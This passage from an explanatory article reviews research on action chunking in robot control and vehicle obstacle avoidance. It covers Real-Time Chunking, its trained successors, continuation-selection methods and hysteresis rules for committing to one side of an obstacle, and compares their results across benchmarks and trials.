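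Consistency may not be the main reason chunks help on standard benchmarks. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, compared chunks with two alternatives. One predicts each action from an observation several steps old. The other picks a recent chunk at random at every step and uses that chunk's action for that step. Success rates are again in per cent.

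| Tasks | One action at a time | Chunks | Older observation | Random recent chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 LIBERO tasks | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Tool-Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

Picking a recent chunk at random did almost as well as keeping to one chunk, or better. Lazzati and colleagues suggest that older observations help because the robot has had less time to drift from what the experts did, and because demonstrators often pause. A policy that sees only the current image can't tell how long a pause has lasted. They also argue that mixing predictions made at different times helps in much the same way as combining several models.

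But their policies showed little sign of two peaks. If recent chunks disagreed about which side of an obstacle to pass on, choosing among them at random would again produce steps that cancel each other out. So the results show that chunks have benefits besides consistency, but they don't show that a car facing an obstacle can do without it.

### Real-Time Chunking

Large robot policies can take a tenth of a second or more to compute a chunk of actions. Meanwhile, the robot can pause or continue with the old chunk, but if it continues, the new chunk may follow a different route. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives an example in which one chunk goes above an obstacle and another goes below it. The paper's method, Real-Time Chunking, makes the new chunk continue the old one.

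Suppose a chunk has 16 actions, numbered from 0 to 15, computing one takes four steps, and the robot starts computing a new one every five steps. When the new chunk is ready, the robot will already have carried out the actions the old chunk specified for steps 0 to 3. The method therefore holds the new chunk to those four actions. The old chunk also has actions for steps 4 to 10, which the robot can still change. The method pulls the new chunk towards them with weights of

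cᵢ(exp(cᵢ) − 1) / (e − 1), where cᵢ = (11 − i)/8

The weight falls from 0.71 at step 4 to 0.01 at step 10, and the last five actions are unconstrained. The method applies these pulls while the policy turns noise into actions, so it works with existing flow and diffusion policies without retraining.

Black and colleagues tested it on 12 simulated tasks involving movements such as throwing, catching and balancing. It handled delays better than the alternatives, including Bidirectional Decoding. Averaging overlapping chunks did poorly even with no delay, which they attribute to the tasks having several solutions.

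They also ran 480 trials on a two-armed robot across six tasks, including folding shirts and lighting a candle with a match. Adding 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay didn't slow Real-Time Chunking, but it did slow the method that paused between chunks. With averaging, the added delay made the robot shake so much that it triggered a protective stop. Real-Time Chunking finished tasks sooner than the pausing method even after the researchers subtracted the pauses, so it probably also made fewer mistakes.

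The extra calculations raised the time to compute a chunk from 76 to 97 milliseconds. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) avoids them by training the policy to continue a given set of actions. The average delay was 108 milliseconds, down from 135 with the original method. In simulation, the new method did better at delays of two steps or more. On a real robot, the two methods were about equally fast and successful at building boxes and making espresso.

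The trained version uses only the actions the robot is certain to carry out. *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (2026) adds a weaker pull towards later actions during training. *World Action Models in Real Time* (2026) describes another successor, Legato, which combines this kind of training with blending between chunks and reportedly produces smoother and faster movements than Real-Time Chunking. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) points out that chunks can also conflict when the robot pauses to compute, so faster hardware alone won't solve the problem.

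Making chunks agree can also remove useful alternatives. *Reactive Real-Time Flow Policies via Asynchronous Distribution Alignment* (Zoellner, O'Mahoney et al., 2026) compared the actions available under Real-Time Chunking with those the original policy would produce from the latest observation. On Tool-Hang, Real-Time Chunking recovered almost none of the original policy's range of actions.

They instead trained a policy to prepare 32 varied continuations while the robot moves. When the robot is ready to switch, a small network takes about 12 milliseconds to pick the one that best fits the latest observation. This method matched the original policy's success on LIBERO. On RoboMimic, a set of harder simulated tasks, it retained about 80 per cent of the original policy's success, roughly 30 percentage points more than earlier methods that compute while the robot moves. Choosing among 32 continuations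 raised success on RoboMimic by 17.2 points with the varied candidates but by only 3.0 with candidates from Real-Time Chunking, probably because those were nearly alike.

The small network scores the candidates with a single bell curve. If the original policy has two equal peaks, the curve's centre lies between them. The network only ranks existing candidates, so it can't output that average, but it could give the highest score to a candidate that passes too close to the obstacle.

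### A network that proposes the side

Engineers can also separate the choice of side from the choice of path. *Imitation Learning of Avoidance Modes for Efficient Multimodal Model Predictive Control* (Lee, Lee and Yoon, 2026) starts with a controller that considers passing each of up to four nearby obstacles on the left or right, which gives 16 combinations for four obstacles. For each combination, an optimiser finds the path that minimises an objective function while keeping the vehicle on the chosen side of each obstacle.

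The controller then compares the cheapest combination with the one it is already following. If their costs are J_best and J_prev, it keeps the current combination when

J_prev ≤ J_best + 0.2 × max((J_prev + J_best)/2, 1)

For example, if the best combination has a cost of 10, the controller switches to it only if the current combination's cost is above about 12.2. This rule is a form of hysteresis, with a margin that grows with the costs.

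Solving 16 problems every 0.2 seconds takes a lot of computing, and each additional obstacle would double the number. Lee and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the combination with the lowest objective value, using 210 simulated runs of the full controller. The optimiser then solves at most two problems, one for the network's proposal and one for the current combination, and the same rule chooses between them. Because the network outputs a left or right decision for each obstacle, it never averages two paths.

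The best side often depends on the gap between two obstacles, so the network receives the predicted width of each gap at the time the vehicle will reach it. When the researchers gradually widened a gap in one test, the full controller and the network both began to use it at a width between 3.22 and 3.54 metres. Networks without information about pairs of obstacles never changed sides.

In 100 simulated runs through mixed traffic, the full controller succeeded 97 times and took 35.5 milliseconds per decision on 16 processor threads. The version with the network succeeded 90 times and took 18.6 milliseconds per decision on one thread. Networks without information about pairs succeeded 80 to 83 times. The simulations had no measurement noise, so they don't test the main benefit of hysteresis.

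The design fails if the network keeps proposing a blocked side. The current combination came from an earlier proposal, so both candidates may be wrong. In some tests with the simpler networks, the vehicle stopped in front of a gap that was too narrow and stayed there until the run ended.

### The price of commitment

The drawback of commitment is that the car reacts slowly when new evidence favours the other side. Suppose the car has started to pass the pedestrian on the left, and braking is no longer possible. With a margin of 50 in expected loss, it changes sides only when the probability that the left is clear falls to 25 per cent. At 30 per cent it stays on the left, with an expected loss of 70, although the right would have an expected loss of 30. If the obstacle is a parked lorry and both sides are safe, the same margin does not increase the expected loss.

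Chunks also delay the response to new observations. A car travelling at 15 metres per second that carries out half a second of actions before replanning covers 7.5 metres without using any new observation.

Replanning more often doesn't always help. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied a robot handling moving objects. In simulation, action chunks of about one second worked best. On a real conveyor belt, one version of the policy did best when it replanned after five actions, and another did best when it replanned after 15. The second version barely moved at the start of each chunk, so frequent replanning kept it from moving much at all. Methods that joined successive chunks smoothly did at least as well as a method that only reduced the delay, though each setting had only 15 to 20 trials on the real robot.

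Li and colleagues also tested a method that replans sooner when the policy's predictions vary widely. It never beat the best fixed replanning interval. They point out that predictions also vary when several actions are equally good, and then a new image doesn't help the robot choose. With two safe ways around an obstacle, the method would therefore replan just when the robot should keep to one side.

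In *CALVIN-MAX*, Pakdamansavoji (2026) tried to measure directly how much keeping to one choice harms performance. The study ran ten policies on simulated tasks and made the same change either when an instruction began or while the robot was moving. For physical changes, such as moving the target or adding an obstacle, the timing made no detectable difference. After a target had moved, the robot passed through the target's old position in only 27 of 150 failures, so most failures didn't come from continuing towards it. When the change affected only what the robot saw, such as noise in the image, success was 5.4 percentage points higher if the change came mid-motion, because the robot had already completed part of the task.

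Success was 9.4 points lower when the robot received a new instruction mid-motion than when it had that instruction from the start. This estimate comes from a small exploratory test, with a 95 per cent interval from 3.6 to 16.4 points.
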